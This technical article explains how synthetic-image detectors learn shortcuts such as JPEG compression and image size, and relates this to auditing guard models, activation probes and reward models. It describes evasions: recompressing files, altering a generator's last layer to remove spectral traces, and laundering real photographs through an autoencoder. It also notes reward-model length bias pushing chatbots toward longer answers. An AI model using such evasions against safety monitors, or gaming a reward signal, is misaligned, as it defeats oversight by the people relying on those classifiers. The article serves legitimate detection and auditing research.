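# Shortcuts in synthetic-image detectors and what they teach about auditing safety classifiers

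## Synthetic-image detectors, shortcuts and safety classifiers

A synthetic-image detector is a classifier that scores how likely an image is to be AI-generated. Content moderators, platform operators and forensic investigators use these detectors because people often cannot tell generated images from photographs by eye. Most detectors are neural networks that learned the distinction from large collections of labelled examples. Nobody wrote down the rule a detector applies, so researchers have had to infer it by experiment, and they have often found a rule that the builders did not intend.

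In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) tested AIDE, a detector published in 2025, on images from a range of generators. Its mean score was about 0.80, on a scale where 0 stands for a photograph and 1 for a generated image. When they saved the same images as JPEG files at quality 90, a mild compression that few viewers would notice, the mean score fell to 0.14. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) had already found that a detector trained on images from the generator BigGAN labelled all of them photographs after JPEG compression at quality 95.

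The BigGAN detector's failure matters beyond image forensics because the detector had near-perfect accuracy on ordinary BigGAN test images. People use classifiers for oversight when they cannot check every item. If a classifier's output depends on a property they do not know about, they cannot tell when to distrust it, while someone who does know can exploit it, as anyone could reverse the image detector's output by saving a file. Classifiers that screen chatbot requests or flag risky actions by AI agents can have the same problem, and high test accuracy is equally weak evidence that they do not.

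### Training and scoring a detector

*Methods and Trends in Detecting Generated Images* (Mahara and Rishe, 2025) describes an influential recipe from 2020. Its developers collected 720,000 training images, half of them photographs and half generated by a model called ProGAN, and trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, to tell the two apart. The network gives each image a score p, and the penalty is −log p for a generated image and −log(1 − p) for a photograph. For a generated image, a score of 0.99 gives a penalty of about 0.01, and a score of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average penalty. The penalty depends only on the score and the image's label, so using any property that separates the two sets will lower it, even if that property has nothing to do with how the images were made.

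The user turns a score into a verdict by picking a threshold, usually 0.5, and treating every image that scores above it as generated. Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts. It can hide poor performance on one class, so many studies also report the share of generated images caught (recall) and the share of photographs wrongly flagged, or they average the accuracies on the two classes into a balanced accuracy. A detector that labels everything a photograph has a balanced accuracy of 50 percent.

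AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image scores higher than a randomly chosen photograph, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. A detector can have a high AUC and low accuracy. If every generated image scores 0.3 and every photograph 0.1, the AUC is 1, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses every generated image. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, found pairings of detector and dataset with an AUC above 0.8 and an accuracy below 50 percent.

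People who use a detector rarely know which generator made a suspicious picture, so researchers also run cross-generator tests, in which they train a detector on one generator's images and test it on another's. The widely used GenImage dataset has eight subsets for this purpose, one per generator, which give an eight-by-eight table of accuracies. High accuracies off the diagonal may mean that the detector has learned something general about generated images, but they may also mean that it relies on a file-handling artifact shared by all eight subsets.

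### GANs, diffusion models and latent diffusion

Each kind of image generator builds pixels differently and so leaves different marks. A generative adversarial network (GAN), such as ProGAN, BigGAN or StyleGAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, the discriminator learns to distinguish those images from real training images, and the generator learns to make them harder to distinguish.

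A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at a time. It learns to do this from real images with noise added to them.

Running those steps on every pixel takes a lot of computation. Latent diffusion models, of which Stable Diffusion is the best known, therefore run them on a much smaller code. These models also include an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a code and a decoder expands the code back into an image. The decoder produces every image that such a model outputs. Passing a photograph through the autoencoder alone produces a near-copy that carries the decoder's marks, which makes it very useful for experiments.

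### The spectrum of an image, and what JPEG does to it

Many of those marks are much easier to find in an image's spectrum than in its pixels. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with its own spatial frequency, direction and strength, and the spectrum records the strengths. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, such as a dark hillside under a bright sky, while high frequencies carry hair, fabric, sharp edges and sensor noise. In photographs, strength falls as frequency rises, roughly following a power law, so a departure from that pattern can be evidence that an image was generated.

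To compare images, researchers usually average the spectrum over rings of similar frequency. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, divide each frequency's distance from zero by the largest distance in the image, split the range into 16 equal bands and average the logarithm of the strength within each band. Without the logarithm, the low frequencies would dominate the faint high ones, where much of the evidence lies.

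JPEG compression works on frequencies too. The encoder cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as 64 frequency coefficients. It then divides each coefficient by a step size from a table and rounds to the nearest whole number. With a step of 10, the encoder stores a coefficient of 13 as 1, which decodes to 10, and a coefficient of 4 as 0, which decodes to 0. The table has larger steps for most high frequencies, because the eye is less sensitive to them. A quality factor from 1 to 100 scales the whole table, and a lower factor means larger steps.

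The rounding strips out fine texture and, at low quality, leaves visible seams between the blocks. *FAIR* (2026) treats both as hazards for detectors that depend on texture. The rounding also makes the coefficients of a compressed image cluster at multiples of the step sizes. Storing an image as PNG, which keeps every pixel exactly, adds no such pattern. A network can pick up the lost texture or the clustering at qualities where a person sees no difference.

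### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of shortcuts in general. In its framework, some of all possible decision rules fit the training data, fewer also work on new test data from the same source (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.), and fewer still also work on test data that differ systematically from the training data (out-of-distribution, or o.o.d.). A shortcut works on i.i.d. test data but fails on o.o.d. test data, while the rule the model's developers intended works on both.

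In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, a network learns to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. At least three rules would sort them correctly: shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) and position. More pictures from the same source cannot show which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, accuracy dropped to chance, so the network had been using position. They also describe a real classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.

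Collecting more data does not reliably help, because a correlation built into the collection process will also appear in the larger dataset. Calling a rule a "shortcut" also presupposes that people intended the model to learn a different one. Nothing in the star and moon pictures makes shape the correct answer. People want the model to use shape, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution depends on who is judging. The working definition of a shortcut in a synthetic-image detector is a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails when an incidental correlation changes.

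### Generation traces, processing traces and content cues

Whether a detector is right for a good reason depends on where its cue comes from. A generation trace is a statistical mark that the generating process leaves in an image. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports an experiment in which photographs were passed through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which barely changes their content. The spectrum of the copies turned upwards at the highest frequencies, away from the curve that photographs follow. Since each copy differs from its photograph only because of the autoencoder, the upturn is evidence of that processing.

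A processing trace is a mark left by compression, resizing or other handling. Both photographs and generated images can carry one, so a trace alone does not reveal an image's origin. It predicts the label only when the people who built the dataset handled the two classes differently, which they often have. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) notes that photographs usually come as JPEG files and generated images often as PNG. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes an extreme case, a test collection in which all the photographs shared one JPEG step-size table and all the generated images shared another, so a program could have separated the two classes using only the file headers.

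Content cues come from what an image shows or how it is styled, such as its subject, composition, polish or a visible watermark. Some are good evidence but easily lost. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed social-media posts containing fabricated pictures to general-purpose AI models that accept images. One model rejected a picture of a train, citing the watermark of the video generator Sora, but accepted the same picture as plausible news footage once the watermark was cropped out.

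*How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) sorts the known shortcuts along similar lines, into image-type cues, semantic content biases and frequency discrepancies. The last category needs to be split by source, because a frequency difference is evidence of generation only if it comes from the generator rather than from file handling.

In practice, generation traces and accidental cues such as compression interfere with one another. JPEG compression reduces the upturn that Stable Diffusion's autoencoder leaves in the spectrum, though the upturn is still visible at quality 60. Grommelt and colleagues point out that diffusion models trained on JPEG photographs also learn to reproduce JPEG-like patterns, so an apparent compression mark can come from the generator. A genuine generation trace doesn't guarantee a useful detector, because another generator's images may lack that trace.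 When the training data contain both a genuine trace and an accidental one, the detector may learn the accidental one. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports a detector trained to distinguish JPEG-compressed photographs from autoencoder copies of photographs. The detector relied entirely on compression, although it could have learned the decoder's marks.

A "meaningful cue" is harder to define in synthetic-image detection than in object recognition. If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, a person who sees which pixels mattered can spot the mistake, because everyone knows what a cow looks like. A good cow classifier should also ignore compression and resizing, which don't change whether the image shows a cow. Ricker and colleagues argue that a detector is in the opposite position. Generated images now often look just like photographs, so the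 correct evidence consists of faint low-level patterns that people cannot see, and ordinary handling alters those patterns or adds similar ones. If a diagram shows that a detector relied on fine noise in a patch of sky, the viewer still cannot tell whether the noise came from an image generator's decoder or a JPEG encoder. A drop in accuracy after compression is also ambiguous, because compression may have destroyed real evidence. To settle such questions, an investigator has to control how the images were made and handled.

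### How well detectors work in 2026

In February 2026, Ren and colleagues published the broadest test of detectors in the form users download. They tested 23 released versions of 16 detection methods on 12 datasets with images from 291 generators, with no retraining and a fixed threshold of 0.5. No detector worked well on every dataset. Mean accuracy ranged from 37.5 percent for CNNSpot to 75.0 percent for Community-Forensics. In the paper's summary table, which leaves out two other versions of Community-Forensics, its mean is 78.0 percent. The detectors' rankings also varied by dataset, with rank correlations between pairs of datasets ranging from 0.01 to 0.87. SAFE scored 99.8 percent on GenImage but 3.2 percent on another collection, far worse than guessing, most likely because that collection was mostly generated images, which SAFE labelled as photographs.

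The generator's age explains part of the spread. Mean accuracy fell from about 79 percent on generators released in 2020 and 2021 to about 38 percent on those from 2024, and was between 18 and 30 percent on recent commercial systems such as Midjourney v7 and Firefly v4. However, coverage was uneven, with only eight detectors run on the hardest dataset.

Later results are consistent with this. Ding and colleagues tested 15 released detectors on 26 generators from 2025 and 2026, and most had an accuracy near 50 percent. AIDE, SAFE and a third detector, BSF, caught at most 0.2 percent of the generated images. Ding and colleagues attribute this to outdated training data, which is plausible, but JPEG compression could also explain AIDE's failure. They re-encoded every image as JPEG to remove differences in file handling, and JPEG compression drove AIDE's scores towards "photograph" in the experiment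 by Ricker and colleagues. The benchmark cannot separate the effect of new generators from the effect of the file format.

Detectors improve a good deal when retrained on a small share of the new images, with AIDE reaching 87.1 percent and the best detector 88.5 percent. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports mean AUCs between 0.825 and 0.934 for five detectors trained on a common newer dataset and tested on 14 generators released after December 2024, so recent images still contain usable evidence. But the gains transfer poorly to other data, and the retrained AIDE dropped to 52.3 percent on DailyBench, a separate collection. Pictures circulated online as evidence for public claims, some of them only partly edited by AI, are harder still. On those, Yu and colleagues measured a mean balanced accuracy of 58.0 percent for ten specialised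 detectors and 73.1 percent for eight general-purpose models.

### Guard models, activation probes and reward models

Safety classifiers are models that score text, actions or internal activity for harm or risk. Like image detectors, they are trained on labelled examples and output a score, and the rule they learn for producing that score is unknown.

A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to label prompts, responses or agent actions as safe or unsafe. Developers place it between the user and the main model to block harmful requests, or use it to monitor an agent's actions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest version, in which a language model receives a fixed instruction and the user's text, and a program extracts the verdict from its reply. A guard about as capable as the model it monitors can double the cost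 of every exchange.

An activation probe needs far less computation, because it uses values that the main model computes anyway. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model produces a long list of internal values. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights, averages the result over all tokens and raises a flag if the score passes a threshold. Google uses more elaborate versions of these probes to catch requests to its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A shortcut would produce that pattern, but so would the averaging itself, because a few harmful sentences barely change the average over a long document.

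Reward models are used earlier, during a chatbot's training. A reward model scores a response by how much people are likely to prefer it. Developers fit it to pairs of responses that people have compared, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. A shortcut in the reward model can therefore change the chatbot's behaviour as well as cause wrong scores. If longer answers happened to win most of the comparisons, the reward model may give higher scores for length itself, and training will then push the chatbot towards longer answers whether or not they are better.

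## Frequency traces that image generators leave behind

Image generators usually compute a small grid of numbers and then enlarge it, often in several steps, until it has as many points as the finished picture. This enlargement, called upsampling, adds values between the existing ones. The usual methods leave a regular pattern that is too faint to see in the picture but often clear in its frequency spectrum.

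### How upsampling marks the spectrum

One standard way to double the length of a row of samples is to insert a zero after each one and then smooth the result with a filter. Call the original row x(n) and its spectrum X(f), where f is the frequency in cycles per sample:

X(f) = Σ x(n) e^(−2πifn)

In the new row u, the old samples sit at the even positions and the odd positions hold zeros, which add nothing to the sum. The new spectrum is therefore

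U(f) = Σ x(n) e^(−2πif·2n) = X(2f)

The spectrum of any sampled signal repeats with period 1, and for real-valued samples it is equally strong at f and −f. A wave at 0.1 cycles per sample therefore also appears in the spectrum at 0.9. Inserting a zero after each sample halves these frequencies to 0.05 and 0.45. The wave at 0.05 is the original, stretched over twice as many samples. The wave at 0.45 is a spurious copy of equal strength, close to 0.5, the highest frequency that a row of samples can represent. Natural images have most of their strength at low frequencies, so the copies put a lot of strength at the top of the spectrum, where photographs have very little.

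The smoothing filter has to remove these copies. The simplest filter, [1, 1], adds each sample to the one before it, which fills every zero with a repeat of its neighbour. It multiplies the amplitude at frequency f by 2cos(πf), which is 1.975 at 0.05 and 0.313 at 0.45, so after filtering the copy has about 16 percent of the original wave's amplitude. The longer filter [1, 2, 1] is the same as applying [1, 1] twice, which reduces the copy to about 2.5 percent but also blurs real detail.

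A constant signal is the simplest case. Inserting a zero after each value turns the row 1, 1, 1, 1 into 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which is a constant ½ plus a wave that alternates between +½ and −½ at frequency 0.5. The filter [1, 1] removes that wave completely and returns a row of ones. But many generators use transposed convolution, in which training sets the filter's weights and need not make them equal. With weights of 1 and 0.8, the output is 1, 0.8, 1, 0.8, repeating. In two dimensions, this ripple is a faint checkerboard.

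Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, proved that enlarging an image by a factor m gives the spectrum U(f) = X(mf), which puts copies of the strong low frequencies around every multiple of 1/m. They showed the effect on a face from a generator that doubled the resolution twice, so m = 4. The face's spectrum had bright blobs at one quarter and three quarters of its width and height, as the formula predicts. The formula cannot predict how strong the blobs will be, because a generator applies further learned filters and non-linear steps after each enlargement.

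### Averaged spectra and noise residuals

Zhang and colleagues used the result to build a detector for CycleGAN, a GAN that turns one kind of picture into another, such as horses into zebras. They trained one network on the pixels of real and generated horse pictures and another on the logarithm of the pictures' spectra. Across 14 kinds of picture, the pixel network averaged 81.2 percent accuracy and the spectrum network 92.9 percent. They also trained a generator to reproduce the photographs it was given, so that its output had the marks of upsampling but no new content. A spectrum network trained on horse photographs and these copies reached 94.0 percent on CycleGAN images, although its training data included none.

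The method's accuracy depended on the training photographs. A spectrum network trained on apple pictures averaged only 57.1 percent accuracy, and 8.4 percent on pictures in the style of Cézanne. Zhang and colleagues point out that heavy compression had removed much of the high-frequency content from the original apple pictures.

In a single image, the scene dominates the spectrum and can hide a weak periodic mark. Averaging the spectra of many images smooths out the differences between scenes and leaves what the images have in common. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) averaged the spectra of 10,000 images per source, using the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that JPEG also uses. The average for real faces faded smoothly towards high frequencies, while the average for StyleGAN faces had a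 grid of bright points and was too strong at the highest frequencies. Grids also appeared in the spectra of other GANs trained on dog pictures. To test whether upsampling was the cause, Frank and colleagues trained three versions of StyleGAN that differed only in their upsampling filter. Longer filters produced fainter grids, as the algebra predicts.

Investigators can refine this method by removing the scene from each image before averaging. They run the image through a denoiser and subtract the result from the original, which leaves a noise residual. Tariang, Corvi and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Image Verification in the Era of Generative AI*, describe how averaging more residuals reveals a weak but stable pattern. This pattern differs between generators, so it can also help identify which one made an image.

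Two other groups reached related results in 2020. One of them, Durall and colleagues, averaged each spectrum into a single curve and trained a classifier on the curves. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, the group attributed the distortion to upsampling and proposed correcting it by penalizing the generator during training for spectra that differ from those of real images.

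Wang and colleagues trained CNNSpot, the ProGAN detector described earlier, and found that it recognised images from GANs not used in its training. They took this as a hint that these generators share systematic flaws. Shared upsampling traces would explain the result, but the network took raw pixels as input and could have used anything the generators had in common. Tariang and colleagues attribute the detector's success on other GANs partly to the 20 categories of picture in its training set, and its robustness to training on blurred and compressed images.

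### A small change to the last layer

Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) showed in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection* that convolutional generators can avoid the excess at high frequencies, which some of this early work had treated as a built-in limit. They reasoned that the cause had to be in the last upsampling step, because a layer producing a small grid cannot directly create the highest frequencies of a larger one. They changed only that step in three GANs that used transposed convolution, replacing the inserted zeros with either repeated neighbours or weighted averages of neighbours, and kept the training procedure the same.

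All 15 versions that inserted zeros had the excess, and 22 of the 24 altered versions followed the curve of real photographs closely. Image quality was about the same. Chandrasegaran and colleagues then tried a published detector that classifies an image by three numbers describing how its spectrum falls off at high frequencies. It caught 68 to 99.9 percent of the images from altered networks that still inserted zeros, but at most 0.5 percent of those from networks that did not. The choice of filter mattered more in StarGAN, which edits photographs of faces, because averaging neighbours removed the excess but repeating them did not.

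They also found that the code Durall and colleagues released combined the spectral penalty with the same kind of change to the last layer. In most of their own tests, that change alone was enough.

These results seem to conflict with those of Frank and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Frank and colleagues found grids in ProGAN, BigGAN and StyleGAN, all of which already repeated or averaged neighbours. Chandrasegaran and colleagues averaged over rings of similar frequency and looked at the top quarter of the curve. Averaging over a ring dilutes an isolated peak, and the earlier upsampling steps, which they did not change, can still produce peaks at lower frequencies. Their change removes the high-frequency excess and defeats any detector that relies on it, but it may leave other parts of the trace.

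### Diffusion models and inherited JPEG traces

The autoencoder's decoder in a latent diffusion model also enlarges a small grid. In *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) averaged residuals from 1,000 images per source and found peaks at the frequencies expected from the algebra. Two latent diffusion models whose decoders enlarge by a factor of 4 had peaks at multiples of ¼, and one that enlarges by 8 had peaks at multiples of ⅛. They also computed the autocorrelation, which measures how similar pixels are to those a fixed distance away. The same traces appeared in it as patterns that repeated every 4 or 8 pixels. Some newer generators had much weaker peaks, but most of these still showed an unnatural repeating pattern in the autocorrelation.

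Besides peaks, generated images differ from photographs in the overall shape of their spectra. Corvi and colleagues compared each generator's ring-averaged spectrum with that of the photographs it was trained on, so that subject matter could not explain the differences. The photographs followed a power law almost exactly. The generated images departed from it, usually with too little strength at middle frequencies, and they reproduced diagonal detail especially poorly. The exception was a collection of face photographs whose spectra had already been altered by resizing, which some generators matched well.

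In one experiment, the usual signs were misleading because they came from the training data. Corvi and colleagues found a strong 8-by-8 grid in images from two diffusion models, ADM and Latent Diffusion. They traced it to the bedroom photographs used for training, which were all JPEG files of quality 75. The models had learned to reproduce the compression marks. When the same two designs were trained on ImageNet, where JPEG traces are barely visible, their images had no such grid.

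An inherited JPEG grid is hard to classify as a generation trace or a processing trace, because the generator put it there but it is identical to the one that processing leaves in millions of photographs. A detector that treats JPEG marks as a sign of a real photograph would wrongly accept these images, while one that learned to associate the grid with these two models would wrongly flag ordinary JPEG photographs.

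### Ordinary JPEG hides the trace

Most of these measurements used files straight from the generator. Ordinary JPEG compression weakens the trace by removing fine detail. Its 8-by-8 blocks also add a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels and has peaks at multiples of ⅛, the same frequencies as the peaks left by a decoder that enlarges by 8. In Corvi and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion images, strong compression hid the original pattern completely.

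Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *CO-SPY*, found that low-level artifacts helped detectors more on new generators than image content did, but were much easier to erase. They took two detectors designed to find such artifacts, trained them on Stable Diffusion images, and tested them on 22 generators. Average accuracy was 85 percent on uncompressed images, and fell by about 17 percent when the images were saved as JPEG at random qualities between 75 and 95. Two detectors that rely more on what an image shows lost only about 2 percent, but scored around 50 percent on the newest generators even without compression.

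Spectral classifiers can still detect images from newer generators under favourable conditions. In *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) trained networks on spectra alone and reached about 85 percent accuracy on images from five generators, including Midjourney v6 and DALL-E 3. Their real photographs were JPEG files from the COCO collection, so compression may account for some of that accuracy.

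### JPEG AI puts a similar trace in photographs

JPEG AI, which became an international standard in February 2025, compresses images with a neural encoder and decoder, much like the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model. In *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024) ran the standard's reference software on real photographs and averaged the residuals. The resulting spectra had peaks similar to those of generated images, but weaker.

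Nine versions of published detectors each wrongly flagged between 0 and 30 percent of photographs as generated when tested on the original files. At the strongest JPEG AI setting, 0.12 bits per pixel, they flagged between 16 and 99 percent, and seven of the nine flagged more than half. Ordinary JPEG barely raised the share of photographs flagged, but it made eight of the nine versions miss more generated images.

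The table gives results for five of the detectors. Two are versions of Wang and colleagues' ProGAN detector, trained with blur and JPEG compression applied to each image with a probability of 10 percent in one version and 50 percent in the other. The latent-diffusion detector was trained on images made by Latent Diffusion. The CLIP-based detector adds one trained layer to a network already trained to match pictures with captions. NPR measures the relationships that upsampling creates between neighbouring pixels.

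| Detector | Photographs flagged: original | JPEG AI, 0.12 bits per pixel | JPEG AI, 1.0 bits per pixel | JPEG, quality 75 | Generated images missed: original | JPEG, quality 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN detector, 10% | 4% | 56% | 6% | 1% | 31% | 60% |
| ProGAN detector, 50% | 1% | 16% | 1% | 0% | 51% | 61% |
| Latent-diffusion detector | 0% | 97% | 0% | 7% | 46% | 37% |
| CLIP-based detector | 2% | 42% | 4% | 3% | 15% | 33% |
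| NPR | 13% | 99% | 97% | 0% | 2% | 100% |

NPR is the most direct test of the upsampling trace and has the most extreme results. It flagged nearly every photograph compressed with JPEG AI, even at 1.0 bits per pixel, where standard measures of visual quality showed almost no loss, so blur is an unlikely explanation. The supplement to *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* reports that WebP and HEIC, two other common formats that don't use neural networks, had the same effect on NPR as ordinary JPEG. They made it miss many more generated images but flag few extra photographs.

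Retraining only partly helped. Cannas and colleagues retrained one detector after converting 20 percent of its training images to JPEG AI. The share of photographs it flagged fell from 96 to 65 percent at 0.12 bits per pixel, and from 32 to 16 percent at 1.0 bits per pixel.

### When the trace is good evidence

A trace is stronger evidence the more often it occurs in generated images than in photographs. On original files, the NPR detector flagged 98 percent of generated images and 13 percent of photographs, so a flag was roughly 7.5 times as likely for a generated image. After JPEG AI compression at 0.12 bits per pixel, it flagged essentially all generated images and 99 percent of photographs. A flag then gives almost no evidence that an image was generated, even though the detector is still responding to a real trace of upsampling.

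Peaks at multiples of ⅛ in an image's spectrum, if neither JPEG blocks nor resizing can account for them, are strong evidence that a decoder that enlarges by 8 processed the image. Concluding from this that the scene is fabricated assumes that photographs do not go through such decoders. That was a safe assumption for most photographs in 2020. It fails for a photograph stored as JPEG AI or passed through an image generator's autoencoder. It can also fail for a photograph in which an inpainting tool has repainted one corner, because the autoencoder may shift the spectrum of the whole frame.

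A detector that treats traces of upsampling as proof of fabrication is using a shortcut in the sense defined earlier. Only the generated images in its training data had passed through a neural decoder, but passing through one does not determine whether the scene is real. Treating a missing trace as proof that an image is a photograph is a less reliable shortcut, because saving the file as JPEG or changing the generator's last layer can remove the trace. The trace is most useful when an investigator knows how a file has been handled, or wants to identify the generator of an image that other evidence suggests is synthetic.

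Detection errors can do harm in either direction. Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Spectral Peaks* that someone could pass a genuine photograph of harmful material through an autoencoder so that investigators dismiss it as synthetic.

### Whether a detector uses the trace

The averaged spectrum of a collection of images can show that a generator leaves a trace and at which frequencies, but not whether a detector uses that trace. A network trained on those images may use all of the trace, only part of it, or something else.

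It is easy to see which frequencies a linear classifier uses because, unlike a deep network, it has a single weight for each one. Frank and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the frequency coefficients of images from their three StyleGAN versions and plotted the weights. On real and StyleGAN faces, a linear rule could separate the two classes completely by their frequency coefficients, whereas the same method reached 75.8 percent accuracy on raw pixels.

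Mandelli and colleagues tested deep detectors by removing the peaks. They took uncompressed images from eight generators, set the Fourier coefficients at and around every multiple of ⅛ or 1/16 to zero, left the average brightness unchanged and converted the result back to pixels. As a check, they built a simple detector that only averages the strength at those grid positions. With a spacing of 1/16, it detected 75 percent of generated images on average, including every image from two of the generators. Removing the peaks eliminated 97 percent of its detections.

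Five of the seven deep detectors had worked well enough on the original images to be worth testing. After the peaks at multiples of 1/16 were removed, three of them lost only 0 to 9 percent of their detections on average, and another lost 26 percent. The fifth, the latent-diffusion detector that had flagged 97 percent of heavily compressed JPEG AI photographs, lost 51 percent. Its dependence on the peaks varied by generator, and it lost 92 percent of its detections on Flux.1 images but none on Leonardo AI images.

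Mandelli and colleagues suggest that training on compressed images led the other detectors to ignore periodic peaks, since JPEG also produces them. Their procedure for removing the peaks may also leave marks. When they applied it to photographs that had passed through an autoencoder, some detectors classified more of them as synthetic than before, and for one detector the share more than doubled. Removing the peaks also leaves other parts of the trace in place, so a detector that passes this test may still depend on the excess strength at the highest frequencies, on the reduced strength at middle frequencies that Corvi and colleagues measured, or on cues lower in the spectrum.

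## How file format and image size became unintended cues

A detector can score well without using any trace of the generator if the photographs and generated images in its dataset were collected or processed differently. In 2024, Grommelt and colleagues showed that this had happened with GenImage, which has one subset for each of eight generators. They tabulated file properties, changed some of the files and recorded how the detectors' classifications changed, without examining the inside of any network.

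### What the files had in common

The audit covered six datasets that researchers often use to train or test detectors. All six stored generated images as PNG files, and five stored photographs as JPEGs. The sixth, the ProGAN collection used to train CNNSpot, stored photographs as PNGs too, but most had originally been JPEGs, and converting a JPEG to PNG preserves the compression artifacts in its pixels.

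The real and generated images also differed in size. Each generator in GenImage produces square images of a fixed size, from 128 by 128 pixels for BigGAN to 1024 by 1024 for Midjourney, while photographs come in many shapes and sizes. In two of the six datasets, the photographs had been resized to 256 by 256 to match the generated images. Resizing makes the dimensions equal, but it may leave resampling marks only in the photographs.

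GenImage takes its photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Most are JPEG files of quality 96 and measure roughly 450 by 450 pixels. A program that only checked for JPEG compression could label nearly all of GenImage correctly.

A difference in the data does not prove that a network uses it. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), which introduced the video benchmark AIGVDBench, tested this by training several networks on real videos compressed with MPEG-4 Part 2 and generated videos compressed with H.264, then testing them on real videos in each format. The mismatch had a negligible effect on accuracy for every network except X3D. To find out whether image detectors used compression, Grommelt and colleagues had to test the detectors themselves.

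### Compressing generated images, then photographs

They trained a ResNet50 detector on each GenImage subset and saved the generated test images as JPEG at lower and lower quality. At quality 95, accuracy averaged over all pairs of training and test generators was 53.9 percent, barely better than guessing. Almost all the errors were compressed generated images that the detectors labelled as photographs.

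A detector could mislabel compressed generated images as photographs either because it treats JPEG marks as a sign of a photograph or because it relies on a faint generation trace that compression has erased. Compressing more generated images can't show which explanation is right, because JPEG compression adds marks and removes detail at the same time.

Photographs have no generation trace to lose, so Grommelt and colleagues repeated the test on them. They used face photographs from FFHQ, a collection of PNG files, and the detector trained on Midjourney images. If compression affected verdicts only by erasing generation traces, it should have made no difference here. Instead, the share of photographs that the detector labelled correctly rose from 80 to 100 percent:

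| | PNG | JPEG 95 | JPEG 90 | JPEG 80 | JPEG 70 | JPEG 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ photographs labelled correctly | 80.45% | 94.84% | 98.93% | 99.95% | 99.99% | 100% |

The photographs measured 1024 by 1024 pixels at every quality setting, the same as Midjourney's output, so image size cannot explain the rise. Compression alone moved the detector's verdict towards "photograph".

The control does not show what in the compressed files the detector responded to. The detector wrongly flagged about a fifth of the PNG photographs, perhaps because their fine noise resembled a generator's, and JPEG compression may have corrected those errors by removing the noise rather than by adding marks of its own. Either way, compression changed the detector's verdicts even though it has nothing to do with where an image came from. Compression may also have erased real traces of generation from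 the generated images, which could explain some of the fall in the first test. The detector must also have used other cues, because it classified four fifths of the PNG photographs correctly, and a detector that relied only on compression would have flagged them all.

Grommelt and colleagues give the FFHQ figures for one detector, but published scores for another method, DIRE, show a similar pattern. DIRE reconstructs an image with a diffusion model and classifies the difference between the original and the reconstruction. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues, 2024) grouped DIRE's results by the photographs in each test set. Its mean AUC was between 0.997 and 0.999 with three collections of JPEG photographs, but fell to 0.397 and 0.455, worse than guessing, with two collections of uncompressed photographs.

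The groups contained different generators, but the gap remains when the generator is the same. In distinguishing Stable Diffusion 1.4 images from photographs, DIRE had an AUC of 0.999 with JPEG photographs and 0.376 with uncompressed ones. Compression cannot fully explain the gap, because DIRE's AUC was only 0.534 with a fourth collection of photographs, which were also JPEGs.

Ricker and colleagues later used the same idea, editing an image and comparing the detector's outputs, to build a systematic measure of bias called the score shift.

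### Errors that follow the generator's output size

The ResNet50 detectors resize every input to 224 by 224 pixels, so the network never receives the original dimensions, but it can still detect their effects. A photograph 450 pixels wide shrinks to half its width, while a 256-pixel image from the generator GLIDE shrinks to about 88 percent. Shrinking an image more alters its fine detail more. A photograph that isn't square also loses more detail along its longer side. Cropping avoids the resizing but leaves another difference, because objects appear larger in a crop from a larger picture.

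Grommelt and colleagues tested for this by sorting ImageNet photographs by size and measuring accuracy in each size range. They used detectors retrained on uniformly compressed images, because the original detectors classified nearly every JPEG photograph as real, whatever its size. The detector trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel images did well on most photographs but poorly on those with a side between 100 and 150 pixels. The detector trained on ADM's 256-pixel images was less accurate on these and on somewhat larger photographs. The Midjourney detector was less accurate on large photographs.

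This evidence is weaker than the compression control because Grommelt and colleagues compared different photographs rather than resizing the same ones, and small ImageNet pictures may differ from large ones in quality or subject. Some size ranges also contained very few pictures. But the BigGAN detector made its errors on small photographs and the Midjourney detector on large ones, which suggests that small photographs were not simply harder to classify.

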